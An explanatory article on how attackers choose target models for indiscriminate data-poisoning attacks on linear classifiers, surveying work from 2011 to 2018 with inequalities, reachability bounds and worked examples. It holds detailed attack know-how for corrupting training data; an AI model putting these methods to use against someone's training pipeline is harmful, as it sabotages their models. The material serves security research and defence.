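# How attackers choose the target model in indiscriminate data poisoning

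## Why the target must be both damaging and reachable

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data. Developers gather much of this data from outside, for example from emails users have marked as spam or from images on the public web, so a person who controls a small part of the supply can influence the model without any access to it. In *indiscriminate* poisoning, the attacker adds bad training data to raise the model's average error on ordinary test data. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) classes this as an attack on the system's availability and distinguishes it from targeted attacks, which aim to have one particular input misclassified, and backdoor attacks, which aim to cause wrong answers only when an input carries a trigger pattern.

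The *victim* is the person or system that trains a model on the clean and poisoned data together. The *clean model* is what the victim would learn from the clean data alone. The *poison fraction*, ε, is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points, so ε = 0.03 means three poisoned points for every hundred clean ones. *Damage* is the rise in test error over the clean model, in percentage points.

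Many indiscriminate attacks have two steps. The attacker first picks a bad model, the *target*, and then builds poisoned points that lead the victim to learn it. Picking the target is hard because most of the worst models are not reachable with a small amount of poison.

### Loss and error

In a linear classifier with two classes, each data point has a list of features x and a label y, which is +1 or −1. The model is a list of weights θ, one per feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products and predicts the sign of the sum. The *margin* m is that sum times the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. *Test error* is the share of test points that the model gets wrong.

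The victim trains its model by minimising the average of a *loss*, a penalty that varies continuously with the margin. It does not minimise error directly because a small change of weights usually alters no prediction, so error doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Support vector machines (SVMs) use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for margins of 1 or more and grows by one for each unit below that. Logistic regression uses log(1 + exp(−m)), which never reaches zero but behaves much like the hinge loss on badly misclassified points. Most victims also add *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights, typically a constant times the sum of their squares.

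A model's loss can easily rise without its error rising. A point with margin −0.1 has a hinge loss of 1.1 and a point with margin −9 has a loss of 10, but each counts as one error. Doubling every weight doubles every margin, which raises the loss on each misclassified point without changing any prediction.

### Two levels, or two steps

Each study has to assume how much the attacker knows. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) assume that the attacker sees the clean training data and the test set, and knows the training procedure. They concede that a real attacker might know less, but argue that a defence should hold against a well-informed one. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) assume that the attacker cannot see the test set, since its owner may keep it private. Their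 attacker estimates damage on separate validation data instead.

An attacker with this knowledge could try to maximise damage directly, which is a *bilevel* optimisation problem. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses poisoned points that maximise the trained model's test loss, with loss standing in for error as it does in training. In the inner problem, the victim trains the model by minimising average loss on the clean and poisoned data. This is still the standard formulation. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses it for neural networks, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses it for logistic regression.

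Poisoned points affect test loss only through the weights the victim learns. To improve a poisoned point by gradient steps, the attacker must therefore work out how moving the point would change those weights. Koh and colleagues do this with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This takes a lot of computation when there are many features, and the search can still get stuck in a poor local optimum.

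An attacker can avoid solving the bilevel problem directly by first choosing the weights that training on the poisoned data should produce. With a convex loss (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one), those weights minimise the training loss exactly when the gradients at that point, summed over clean and poisoned data, cancel. The attacker computes the clean data's part of the sum once, then looks for poisoned points whose gradients offset it. On the Enron spam dataset, an attack of this kind reached 17% test error in 27 seconds without a graphics processor, while gradient ascent on the bilevel problem took 286 minutes with one.

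Koh and colleagues call the chosen weights *decoy parameters*, while most later work uses "target model" or "target parameters". Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, argue for the two-step split as a general method because the attacker can express almost any goal through the choice of target and leave the second step unchanged. Model-targeted attacks are easy to confuse with targeted attacks because of their name. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) distinguishes an indiscriminate model-targeted attack, which aims at a model with low test accuracy, from a targeted attack, which needs a model that gets a single test sample wrong.

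The split does not specify how to choose the target. Suya and colleagues left that question open and used the 2018 heuristic, which trains the target on label-flipped data. Lu and colleagues objected in 2022 that such a target is not guaranteed to solve the original bilevel problem. A target can fail because it causes too little damage or because the victim will not learn it.

### What a target costs

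A simple inequality governs the second kind of failure. Leave regularisation out, and write C(θ) for a model's average loss on the clean data and P(θ) for its average loss on the poisoned points. For each clean point there are ε poisoned ones, so the victim in effect minimises C(θ) + εP(θ). Let t be the target and c the clean model. If the victim is to prefer t to c, the target must have the lower total (or at least tie):

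C(t) + εP(t) ≤ C(c) + εP(c)

Moving the clean terms to one side gives

C(t) − C(c) ≤ ε × (P(c) − P(t))

The left side is the *excess clean loss*, which is how much worse the target fits the clean data than the clean model does. The bracket on the right is the clean model's loss minus the target's, averaged over the poisoned points. The poisoned points must therefore be ones that the target fits well and the clean model fits badly, and ε scales down the advantage they give. With ε = 0.03 and an excess clean loss of 0.06, the gap must average at least 0.06 / 0.03 = 2. Under the hinge loss, a point that the target fits perfectly has a gap of at least 2 only if the clean model gives it a margin of −1 or lower.

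An attacker who could place points anywhere could easily find a gap of 2, or of 2,000. Real attackers can add only points from a *feasible set*. Pixels must lie in a fixed range, word counts must be non-negative whole numbers, and the victim may filter out points too far from the rest of their class. Koh and colleagues regard this filter as essential, since without a bound on distance the attacker can change the model arbitrarily.

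Bounded features cap the gap. For the hinge loss, a result of Suya and colleagues implies that if no feature exceeds q in absolute value, the gap at any point is at most q times the distance between target and clean model, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences of their weights. (The logistic loss obeys the same bound, because it too never falls by more than one unit per unit of margin.) Put into the inequality, this becomes

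excess clean loss ≤ ε × q × distance

For pixels between 0 and 1, an excess clean loss of 0.06 at ε = 0.03 requires a target at least 2 away from the clean model. Moving the target further out along the same line never lowers the poison fraction that the bound requires, because the cap grows in proportion to the distance and convexity makes the excess clean loss grow at least as fast. The size of the feasible set also matters in theory that does not start from a target. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove for Gaussian data that linear models can withstand even an optimal attack when that set is small and the classes are compact and well separated.

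### Equal error, unequal loss

An attacker cannot rank targets by damage alone, as a small example shows. Suppose there are 100 clean points with two features each, and the test set has the same make-up. For a linear model without a constant term, flipping the signs of a −1 point's features and relabelling it +1 changes nothing, so we can treat every point as labelled +1. Ninety points then lie at (2, 0), five "near" points at (1, 2) and five "far" points at (1, −6). The weights (1, 0) give every point a margin of at least 1, and therefore zero hinge loss, so we use them as the clean model.

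Two candidate targets differ only in the sign of the second weight, and each misclassifies only one group of points. Target N, with weights (1, −1), gives the near points a margin of −1, while target F, with weights (1, 1), gives the far points a margin of −5.

| Model | Weights | Test error | Average clean loss | Average gap needed at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | (1, 0) | 0% | 0 | – |
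| Target N | (1, −1) | 5% | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Target F | (1, 1) | 5% | 0.30 | 10 |

Suppose the attacker can use features between −6 and 6. Both targets lie at distance 1 from the clean model, so the gap cannot exceed 6. Target F cannot be reached with three poisoned points, while target N passes the test. An attacker who ranked the two by test loss would still choose F, because its loss is three times as high even though both targets make the same number of mistakes.

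The 2020 experiments of Suya and colleagues include a real pair of this sort. They attacked a linear SVM that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 clean training images. Two of their targets had test accuracies of 88.8% and 88.9%, but their total losses on the clean training data were 4,941 and 3,233, or 0.38 and 0.25 per image. Ignoring regularisation, at ε = 0.03 the first target would need an average gap larger than the second's by about 4.4, for practically the same damage.

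### Rivals other than the clean model

A target must satisfy the inequality, but doing so does not guarantee that the victim will choose it. The victim picks the model that fits the mixture best, and another model may fit it better than both the target and the clean model.

Suppose the attacker targets N and adds three copies of a point at (−5, −6) with label +1. Each copy has a loss of 6 under the clean model and none under N, which is the largest gap the feature range allows. Summed over all 103 points, the loss is now 18 for the clean model and 10 for N, so the victim prefers N of the two. But shrinking both of N's weights by a tenth, to (0.9, −0.9), lowers the total to 9.8, so the victim would not settle on N. No other three points would have worked either, because this shrinking lowers the loss on the five near points by 0.5 in total and adds at most 0.1 for any poisoned point. N therefore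 needs at least five poisoned points. By the same reasoning, F needs at least 25, because it gets its misclassified points wrong by five times the margin.

Suya and colleagues turned the comparison with rivals into a general lower bound, this time with regularisation. Write R(θ) for the regularisation penalty, r for any rival model, n for the number of clean points and G for the largest gap between the rival's loss and the target's at any feasible point. The number of poisoned points must then be at least

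n × (C(t) − C(r) + R(t) − R(r)) / (G + R(r) − R(t))

for every rival r, so the rival that gives the largest value sets the bound. With the clean model as the rival and no penalty, the formula reduces to the inequality above. If the target has larger weights than the rival, the penalty raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom, and the target costs more poison on both counts.

Checking that a target neural network has a lower loss than every alternative is infeasible, so Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, use a condition on the gradient instead. They call a target *reachable* at a given poison fraction if some permitted set of poisoned data makes the average gradient of the loss over the clean and poisoned data zero at the target. For convex losses, this means that the target minimizes the loss on the mixture.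 For neural networks the condition is weaker, since the gradient can also be zero at points that are not minima. They show that raising the poison fraction can only add to the set of reachable targets, and for some models they compute a threshold, τ, below which a given target cannot be reached. They count a target as acceptable if it lowers accuracy by the required amount, and poisoning succeeds if any acceptable target is reachable.

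An attacker doesn't need the victim to reach the target exactly, though. After training on the three points aimed at N, the victim in the example learns weights of about (0.5, −0.58). These weights differ from N but still get all five near points wrong, so they do the same 5 points of damage that N would. Three points built the same way for F, at (−5, 6), lead to weights of about (0.5, −0.08) and no errors. Koh and colleagues similarly found in their experiments that aiming at an ambitious target the poison could not reach sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a modest one.

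## 2011 to 2017: Attacks with no target, or with a target given in advance

Early attacks on SVMs had no target model. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM's training by *label flipping*, which gives a data point the wrong label and leaves its features unchanged. They chose which labels to flip with a heuristic, and the bad model was whatever the victim learned from the flipped data.

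### Choosing which labels to flip

*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) replaced the heuristic with an optimisation problem. The attacker may flip a limited number of labels in the victim's training set and wants the resulting SVM to have the highest possible loss on a test set. The effect of one flip depends on the others, so an exact solution requires comparing whole combinations, and there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search and stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation.

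Their workable rule is to look for a set of flipped labels that the clean model fits badly and the newly trained model fits well. For each training point, flipped or not, they take its loss under the new model minus its loss under the clean model. They minimise the sum of these differences plus a penalty on large weights. This is the gap from the previous section with its sign reversed, except that they now solve for the new model as well as the flips.

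The rule contains no term for damage, but it tends to cause damage anyway. If the new model gives a flipped point a margin of 1, it gives the same point with its true label a margin of −1. So whenever the victim fits a flipped label, it misclassifies that point, and it probably misclassifies nearby test points too.

The algorithm, called ALFA, alternates between two steps. It holds the model fixed and picks the labels that minimise the sum, then holds the labels fixed and retrains the SVM. It usually converges within 5 to 10 rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300 training points.

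Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler rules: flipping the labels of random points, of the points nearest the decision boundary, and of the points furthest from it. They first used artificial two-dimensional data with 100 training points, 20 flipped labels and 800 test points. They trained a linear SVM and one with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows a curved boundary. The table gives the test error.

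| Pattern and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, linear SVM | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, RBF SVM | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, linear SVM | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, RBF SVM | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

These attackers had a large budget. Flipping 20 of 100 labels leaves 80 clean points, so ε is 0.25. It also removes 20 correct labels, which an attacker who can only add data cannot do.

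On ten real datasets, the researchers measured what share of the labels each rule had to flip before test error reached 50%, the level of random guessing. With 200 training points and an RBF kernel, ALFA needed between 2.2% and 22.3%, less than any other rule on every dataset. With the linear kernel and the same training size, flipping the furthest points took fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten datasets and the same number on another, although the researchers write that ALFA needed the fewest. For linear models, working out the victim's reaction often gained little over a rule that uses only the clean model.

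Another weakness of flipping the furthest points was that on some datasets it pushed the RBF SVM's error above 50%, so a user could recover useful predictions by reversing them. ALFA kept the error near 50%, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to the attack taking the victim's reaction into account.

The 2011 paper had also proposed a defence that corrects the SVM's kernel matrix (the table of similarities between training points). Xiao and colleagues found that the corrected SVM resisted random label flips but was still very vulnerable to ALFA.

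Attackers can also move the poisoned points themselves. *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) does this by using gradient ascent to increase the error on validation data. This approaches the bilevel problem directly, and here too the final model is whatever the search produces.

### A target given in advance

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) gives the attacker an explicit target model. The idea came from *machine teaching*, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Mei and Zhu's attacker takes the place of the teacher, who knows from the start what model the student should learn.

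The attacker's total cost is a *risk*, which measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants, plus an *effort*, which measures how much the attacker changed the data. In their attack on an SVM, the attacker can alter the features of existing points but not their labels. If w is the learned weight vector, w* the target, X₀ the original table of features and X the altered one, the attacker minimises

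½‖w − w*‖² + (λ/2)‖X − X₀‖²

where each term squares the differences and adds them up, and λ sets the price of changing the data. The attacker need not reach w* exactly. If the last stretch costs more in altered data than it saves in distance, the best attack stops short.

To solve this, Mei and Zhu replace the victim's training problem with the conditions that its solution must satisfy, then improve the data by gradient steps, retraining after each one. They described the SVM version as convex, but Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) report in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that Mei and Zhu later told them this was incorrect. The search may therefore miss the attack that takes the least effort.

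One experiment used 1,600 wines with 11 measured features each, labelled good or bad by a quality score. The imagined attacker wanted it to look as if only alcohol content mattered. To get a target, Mei and Zhu replaced the quality labels with labels showing whether each wine's alcohol content was above or below average, then trained a second SVM on the relabelled data and used its weights as w*. Their attack brought the victim's model to the target with an effort of 370. A naive attack, which moved every wine to the nearest position where the target had zero loss on it, needed an effort of 515.

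The attacker chose the target for a spam filter in a similar way. They wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", so they set that word's frequency to zero in every email and trained a logistic regression on the altered emails to get the target. Training the victim on those emails would also have produced the target, but with an effort of 390, compared with 232 for the optimised attack.

Neither target was meant to do much damage. Mei and Zhu call their goals "fictitious but illustrative", and they report the distance from the target and the attacker's effort, but not test error. Distance is a poor measure of damage because two models equally far from w* can have very different test errors. An attacker who just wants high error would still need to know which w* to supply.

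In their third experiment, the attacker specified a condition for the model to meet instead of a single target model. The data were the yearly number of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000, which a fitted line shows falling by about 0.1 days a year. The attacker wanted to hide the warming trend, so any line that didn't slope downwards would do, and the optimisation produced a flat one. The best attack changed every year a little when effort was measured as the sum of squared changes, but made one large change to the final year when effort was the sum of absolute changes. An attacker can thus specify an outcome and leave the choice of model to the optimisation. This is easy when the outcome is the sign of one coefficient, but a condition on test error is much harder to include in the optimisation problem.

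### The min-max attack

Steinhardt and colleagues set out to measure the most damage any attack could do to a victim who filters the data before training on it. They avoided the bilevel problem by changing what the attacker maximises.

First they replaced test loss with the clean training loss C(θ), which is reasonable if the model doesn't overfit. Then they replaced C(θ) with the combined loss that the victim minimises, C(θ) + εP(θ), which is at least as large because losses are never negative. They also assumed that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data. The result is a min-max problem with no target, in which the attacker chooses poisoned points to maximise the same loss that the victim chooses weights to minimise.

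The new problem gives upper bounds almost for free. For any model θ, let W(θ) be the highest loss that any feasible point can have. Whatever the attacker adds, the victim could still choose θ and pay at most

U(θ) = C(θ) + ε × W(θ)

The victim picks the model with the lowest combined loss, so that loss can't exceed U(θ) after training, and neither can the clean loss. In the 100-point example from the previous section, with features between −6 and 6, the clean model (1, 0) has zero clean loss, and its highest possible loss on a single point is 7. With three poisoned points, U is 0.03 × 7 = 0.21. A misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack with three points can make the victim misclassify more than 21 of the 100 points.

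To tighten the bound, the algorithm searches for the model with the smallest U. In each round, it finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the clean data and on that point. The lowest U found is the certificate, and the points from all the rounds form the attack. For convex losses and a fixed filter, the difference between the certificate and the combined loss that the attack achieves shrinks towards zero with more rounds.

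Steinhardt and colleagues tested this on MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s against 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs against fish). The filter removed points too far from the centre of their class, measured both by straight-line distance and along the line joining the two centres. The first experiments used an "oracle" filter that knew the true centres, so poison could not affect it. At ε = 0.3, they certified that test error could not exceed 7% on MNIST-1-7 or 10% on Dogfish, subject to their approximations. Clean error was about 1% on both, so poisoning could raise error by at most about 6 and 9 percentage points, respectively. No attack they tried pushed error above 4%. Adding clean points with flipped labels, where the filter allowed them, was too weak, and gradient ascent on test loss seemed to get stuck in local optima.

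Text was easier to attack. On IMDB film reviews, the min-max attack raised test error from 12% to 23% at an ε of only 0.03, even against the oracle filter. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's nearly 90,000 word features, many of them irrelevant, which give the attacker more room without separating the classes more.

A real filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. At ε = 0.3, the attack against such a filter raised error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. On MNIST-1-7, the attack put most of its weight on a single location. This moved the estimated centre of one class and rotated the line along which the filter measures distance, so the poison could sit far on the other side of the opposite class. The limit with the oracle was 7%, so much of the damage depended on corrupting the filter. The filter still protected MNIST-1-7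 when ε was 0.05 or less.

Koh and colleagues later ran their own gradient attack on MNIST-1-7 at ε = 0.3. It raised error by 1.1 points when they computed the filter once from clean data, and by 7.5 points when they updated it as the poison moved. The second figure is still far below 39, and they attribute the gap partly to the specialised solver used in 2017.

### When the victim does not fit the poison

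Replacing C(θ) with C(θ) + εP(θ) is safe for a certificate, since it can only make the bound too high. It can be a serious mistake for an attack, because the attacker can then increase the objective by raising P(θ), the loss on the poisoned points, without harming test predictions.

The two quantities are close when the victim fits the poison well, because P(θ) is then near zero. In the image experiments with the oracle filter, Steinhardt and colleagues found that the model fitted the poison almost perfectly except at small ε. They explain that the model fits the poisoned points once there are enough of them that doing so lowers the total training loss. With fewer poisoned points, the trained model still fits the clean data and has a high loss on the poison.

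The 100-point example shows how far this can mislead an attacker. With three poisoned points, the highest combined loss comes from placing all three at (−6, 6) with label +1. The victim then learns weights of about (0.5, −0.08). Compare this with the three points at (−5, −6) that the attacker built for target N:

| Poisoned points | Combined loss | Part due to poison | Clean loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
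| Three at (−6, 6), chosen by min-max | 0.168 | 0.135 | 0.033 | 0% |
| Three at (−5, −6), aimed at target N | 0.083 | 0 | 0.083 | 5% |

The min-max attack scores twice as high on its own objective but does no damage. About four fifths of its combined loss comes from the three points that the victim does not fit. Fitting them would add at least 0.225 to the clean loss, more than the 0.168 the victim incurs by not fitting them. With six copies at the same place, the victim would fit them and get the five far points wrong.

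An attacker with a small budget therefore needs poisoned points that the victim will fit, but the min-max objective doesn't require this. Koh and colleagues added the requirement in 2018 by first choosing decoy parameters and then allowing only poisoned points with low loss under those parameters.

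## 2018: Training a target on label-flipped data

Koh and colleagues wanted decoy parameters that had high test error but that an attacker could still produce with a permitted set of poisoned points. A target with high loss on the clean data is hard to reach, so the attacker needs a model that fits that data almost as well as the clean model does but misclassifies many more test points. To find one, they trained a model in the ordinary way on clean data mixed with some wrongly labelled points.

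### The procedure

The attacker sets a loss threshold γ and a number of repeats r, then takes five steps:

1. Train the clean model on the clean data.
2. Compute its loss on every test point and select the points with a loss above γ.
3. Flip the labels of the selected points.
4. Add r copies of each flipped point to the clean data.
5. Train a new model on the enlarged dataset and take its weights as the target.

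The attacker uses the flipped points only to produce the target and then throws them away, so the victim never sees them. To use against the victim, the attacker builds a different and usually much smaller set of poisoned points that leads to the same weights.

Suppose there are 10,000 clean points and the threshold selects 400 test points. With r = 5, the attacker trains the target on 2,000 flipped points, or 0.2 for every clean point. At ε = 0.03, however, the attacker can add at most 300 poisoned points to the victim's training data. The attacker could simply use flipped test points for these. Koh and colleagues tried an attack of this kind, a variant of Xiao and colleagues' 2012 method. It ran quickly but did much less damage than attacks that also chose the features of the poisoned points.

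For a linear SVM, both training runs are convex problems that a standard solver handles well, so the attacker can produce many candidate targets by varying γ and r. Koh and colleagues build an attack for each candidate and keep the one that gives the highest test loss.

### A bound on the target's clean loss

The retraining step puts a limit on how badly the target can fit the clean data. As before, write C(θ) for a model's average loss on the clean data, t for the target and c for the clean model. Write F(θ) for the average loss on the flipped points, using their wrong labels, and w for the number of flipped points (counting copies) divided by the number of clean points. The target minimises C(θ) + wF(θ), so its total can't be higher than the clean model's:

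C(t) + wF(t) ≤ C(c) + wF(c)

Moving the flipped term to the right gives

C(t) ≤ C(c) + w × (F(c) − F(t))

Losses are never negative, so dropping F(t) can only raise the right side:

C(t) ≤ C(c) + w × F(c)

The target's loss on clean data is thus at most the clean model's loss on that data plus w times the clean model's loss on the flipped points. Koh and colleagues include the regularisation penalty in the loss, and the same steps still work.

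Suppose the clean model has an average loss of 0.10 on the clean data and 0.5 on the flipped points, and w is 0.2, as in the example above. The target's clean loss is then at most 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20, so its excess clean loss is at most 0.10.

If the excess really is 0.10, the basic inequality from the first section still requires the clean model's loss on the poisoned points to exceed the target's by at least 0.10 / 0.03 = 3.3 on average at ε = 0.03. The flipped points have an average gap of only 0.5, and they are enough to produce the target because there are 0.2 of them per clean point. The attacker may add only 0.03 per clean point, so the poisoned points need an average gap nearly seven times as large. The bound doesn't show whether the feasible set contains such points.

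### Where the argument is informal

The inequality is exact, and it holds even with an imperfect solver, as long as the new model does at least as well as the clean model on the enlarged dataset. Koh and colleagues give what they describe as an informal argument that the extra term w × F(c) is likely to be small. They point out that the attacker can keep the number of flipped points low. They also argue that a point on which the clean model had a high loss will probably have a low loss once its label is flipped.

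For the hinge loss, we can make the second claim precise. A point with margin m has a loss of max(0, 1 − m) with its true label and max(0, 1 + m) with the flipped one. If the loss before flipping is above γ, the margin is below 1 − γ, so the loss after flipping is below 2 − γ (or zero, if γ is 2 or more). With a threshold of 1.5, F(c) is therefore at most 0.5.

Such a threshold selects only points with margins below −0.5, which the clean model already gets wrong. A target that learns their flipped labels only repeats those mistakes, so it adds no damage.

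Lower thresholds have a milder form of the same problem. Any point that the clean model classifies correctly has a positive margin, so its loss after flipping is above 1. If the average loss after flipping is 0.5, the clean model can have classified fewer than half of the flipped points correctly before the flip. In general, when F(c) is below 1, the share of flipped points that could become new errors is smaller than F(c). Keeping F(c) low therefore keeps the target's clean loss low but also limits how many new errors the flipped points can directly supply. When F(c) is zero, the clean model already fits the enlarged dataset as well as any model can, so retraining need not change it.

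The target may also misclassify test points that the attacker did not flip, because a boundary that moves to fit flipped points near it can move past others. This could add a good deal of damage, but the bound does not quantify it.

Koh and colleagues say that the target might have a high test loss, since its training data included flipped test points, but they do not prove that it has a high test error. Their expectation is in some tension with the target's low clean loss. If test loss stays close to clean training loss, as the min-max attack assumes, a target with a slightly higher clean loss should have only a slightly higher test loss.

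The target can still have a much higher test *error*, because some errors add very little loss. A point with margin 0.1 has a hinge loss of 0.9, so pushing it just past the boundary adds slightly more than 0.1. Misclassifying a point with margin 1, which starts with no loss, adds at least 1. With an excess clean loss of 0.10, the target could misclassify at most a tenth of the clean points if they all had margins of 1 or more, but several times as many if they started near the boundary. This is a better reason to select points with a high loss before flipping, provided γ is below 1 so the selection includes some points the clean model gets right.

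### Loss before or after flipping

The 2018 paper describes the threshold in two ways. The algorithm and the argument for it apply γ to the loss with the true label, before flipping. The description of the experiments refers instead to the loss with the flipped label. These two losses move in opposite directions, as a few margins show:

| Clean model's margin | Loss with true label | Loss with flipped label |
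|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 |

An attacker who keeps points whose loss is above γ = 1.5 selects only the top row when computing the loss with the true label, and only the bottom two rows when computing it with the flipped label. For any threshold of 1 or more, the two selections share no points.

The choice of points to flip affects how much excess clean loss the bound allows. If the flipped points have an average loss of 6 under the clean model and w is 0.2, the bound allows an excess clean loss of 1.2, twelve times as much as in the worked example. The target could also make far more new errors, since the clean model gets all of those points right. Flipping them gives the attacker a more ambitious target, but the bound no longer guarantees that its excess clean loss is small.

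If the attacker instead keeps points whose flipped loss is *below* a threshold, the two rules mostly agree, because both favour small or negative margins. With the hinge loss, the flipped-label rule has the practical advantage that it can still rank points on which the clean model has zero loss. For example, margins of 1 and 5 both give a loss of zero with the true label, but losses of 2 and 6 with the flipped one.

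Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) published a revised version in the journal *Machine Learning*. Its argument again concerns points that had a high loss before flipping, but this doesn't show which rule the 2018 experiments used to choose their targets. If the code selected points with a high loss after flipping, the argument for a low clean loss does not apply to those targets.

### The number of copies as a weight

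Koh and colleagues introduce r as a number of repeats, but it is easier to understand as a weight. The reading that follows is not theirs, though it uses only standard facts about weighted sums. Training on r copies of a point has the same effect as multiplying that point's loss by r. If the attacker selects k test points and there are n clean points, the target minimises

C(θ) + w × F(θ), with w = r × k / n

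If the target model minimises this sum, no model that fits the flipped points at least as well has a lower clean loss, because such a model would have a lower sum. This is why it makes sense to retrain instead of, say, reversing some of the clean model's weights by hand.

Raising r moves the target along the curve of best trade-offs. Take two weights w₁ < w₂ with targets t₁ and t₂. Each target is at least as good as the other at its own weight, and adding the two inequalities leaves

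(w₂ − w₁) × (F(t₂) − F(t₁)) ≤ 0

So the flipped loss can't rise as the weight grows, and by the same reasoning the clean loss can't fall. If the losses are convex, the trade-off curve between them is also convex, and every best trade-off (apart from the extreme ends) minimises the weighted sum for some weight. Sweeping r gives points on this curve, but evenly spaced values of r may not give evenly spaced points, and many values can give the same target. Changing γ changes which data points are in the flipped set, and so changes the curve.

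The 100-point example from the first section, with 90 points at (2, 0), five near points at (1, 2) and five far points at (1, −6), shows what a sweep can find and what it can miss. The clean model (1, 0) has zero hinge loss on every point, so no positive threshold on the loss before flipping would select anything. Suppose the attacker instead flips the ten points with the smallest margin, which are the near and far points. Without regularisation, the sweep gives:

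| Copies of each flipped point | Target weights | Clean loss | Flipped loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 27 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.10 | 1 | 5% |
| 29 or more | (−1, 0) | 2.90 | 0 | 100% |

With one copy, the flipped points cancel the correctly labelled ones and many models tie. With 28 copies, the two targets in the table tie. The target (−1, 0) is the clean model with its sign reversed. At ε = 0.03 it would need an average gap of about 97, but the feature range allows at most 12.

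The target (0.5, 0.25) is much more useful. It gets the five far points wrong, as target F did in the first section, but by a margin of −1 instead of −5. Four poisoned points are enough to reach it, for example four copies of (−5, 5.5) with label +1, whereas F needed at least 25. It needs fewer because the flipped loss falls to zero once the model gets a point wrong by a margin of 1. Retraining therefore can't lower the loss on that point by making the mistake more extreme, and F needed so many poisoned points because its mistakes were extreme.

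Yet the sweep misses a better target, the weights (0.5, −0.5), which get the five near points wrong with a clean loss of 0.075. Two poisoned points at (−4, −6) with label +1 make the victim learn these weights, doing the same 5 points of damage with half the poison. The sweep misses them because they fit the flipped far points very badly, which raises their average flipped loss to 2.5. A best trade-off between clean loss and flipped loss need not be a best trade-off between clean loss and test error. If the attacker had flipped only the near points, retraining with two or more copies would have given a target that gets those points wrong.

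This weighting is related to *adversarial reweighting*, in which an adversary weights the training examples to maximize the learner's loss while the learner fits the weighted data. Developers use it to improve a model's performance on examples it would otherwise fit poorly. The attacker here also changes how much each example counts, but gives the extra weight to examples with wrong labels, so fitting the weighted data harms the model.

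When the margin m is between −1 and 1, we can treat a flipped point as a correctly labelled point with negative weight. The two hinge losses, 1 − m and 1 + m, add up to 2, so adding the flipped point's loss is the same as subtracting the correctly labelled point's loss, apart from a constant. Subtracting test loss outright would be riskier, because the loss on a misclassified point has no upper limit and training could keep lowering the total forever by making a few mistakes worse.

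The procedure gives every selected point the same weight, and the attacker tries a limited set of values instead of optimising that weight. Giving each point its own weight would let the attacker flip only the near points, but there would be many more combinations to try.

### Pruning the candidates

Varying γ and r produces more candidates than are worth attacking with. Koh and colleagues therefore drop a candidate if another has both a higher test error and a lower training loss. Suppose the sweep gives these four:

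| Candidate | Test error | Training loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0.15 | Keep |
| B | 18% | 0.20 | Keep |
| C | 15% | 0.26 | Drop, because B is better on both |
| D | 27% | 0.40 | Keep |

The rule compares test error directly, which corrects for some of the mismatch between error and flipped loss. But it can't recover a target that the sweep never produced, and it doesn't determine which of the remaining targets to use. D would do the most damage if the victim learned it, but a small amount of poison may only be enough to make the victim learn A or B. The attacker has to run the rest of the attack to find out.

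How much time the pruning saves depends on that second step. Canceling the gradients at a target is fast, but the improved min-max attack, which uses the target to restrict its choice of poisoned points, took 28 minutes to process its first candidate on Enron. Running it on a long list of targets would take a long time.

The rule can also drop a target that would have been easier to reach. If the training loss here means loss on the clean data, as the purpose of the rule suggests, it reflects the excess clean loss but not the gap that the feasible set allows. The first section showed that this gap can grow with the distance between the target and the clean model. For example, with pixels between 0 and 1, one target might have an excess clean loss of 0.06 at distance 1, and another an excess of 0.08 at distance 2. The bound requires a poison fraction of at least 0.06 for the nearer target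 and 0.04 for the further one. If the nearer target has a slightly higher test error, the rule drops the further one even though it might be reachable with less poison.

### The victim's filter and the test set

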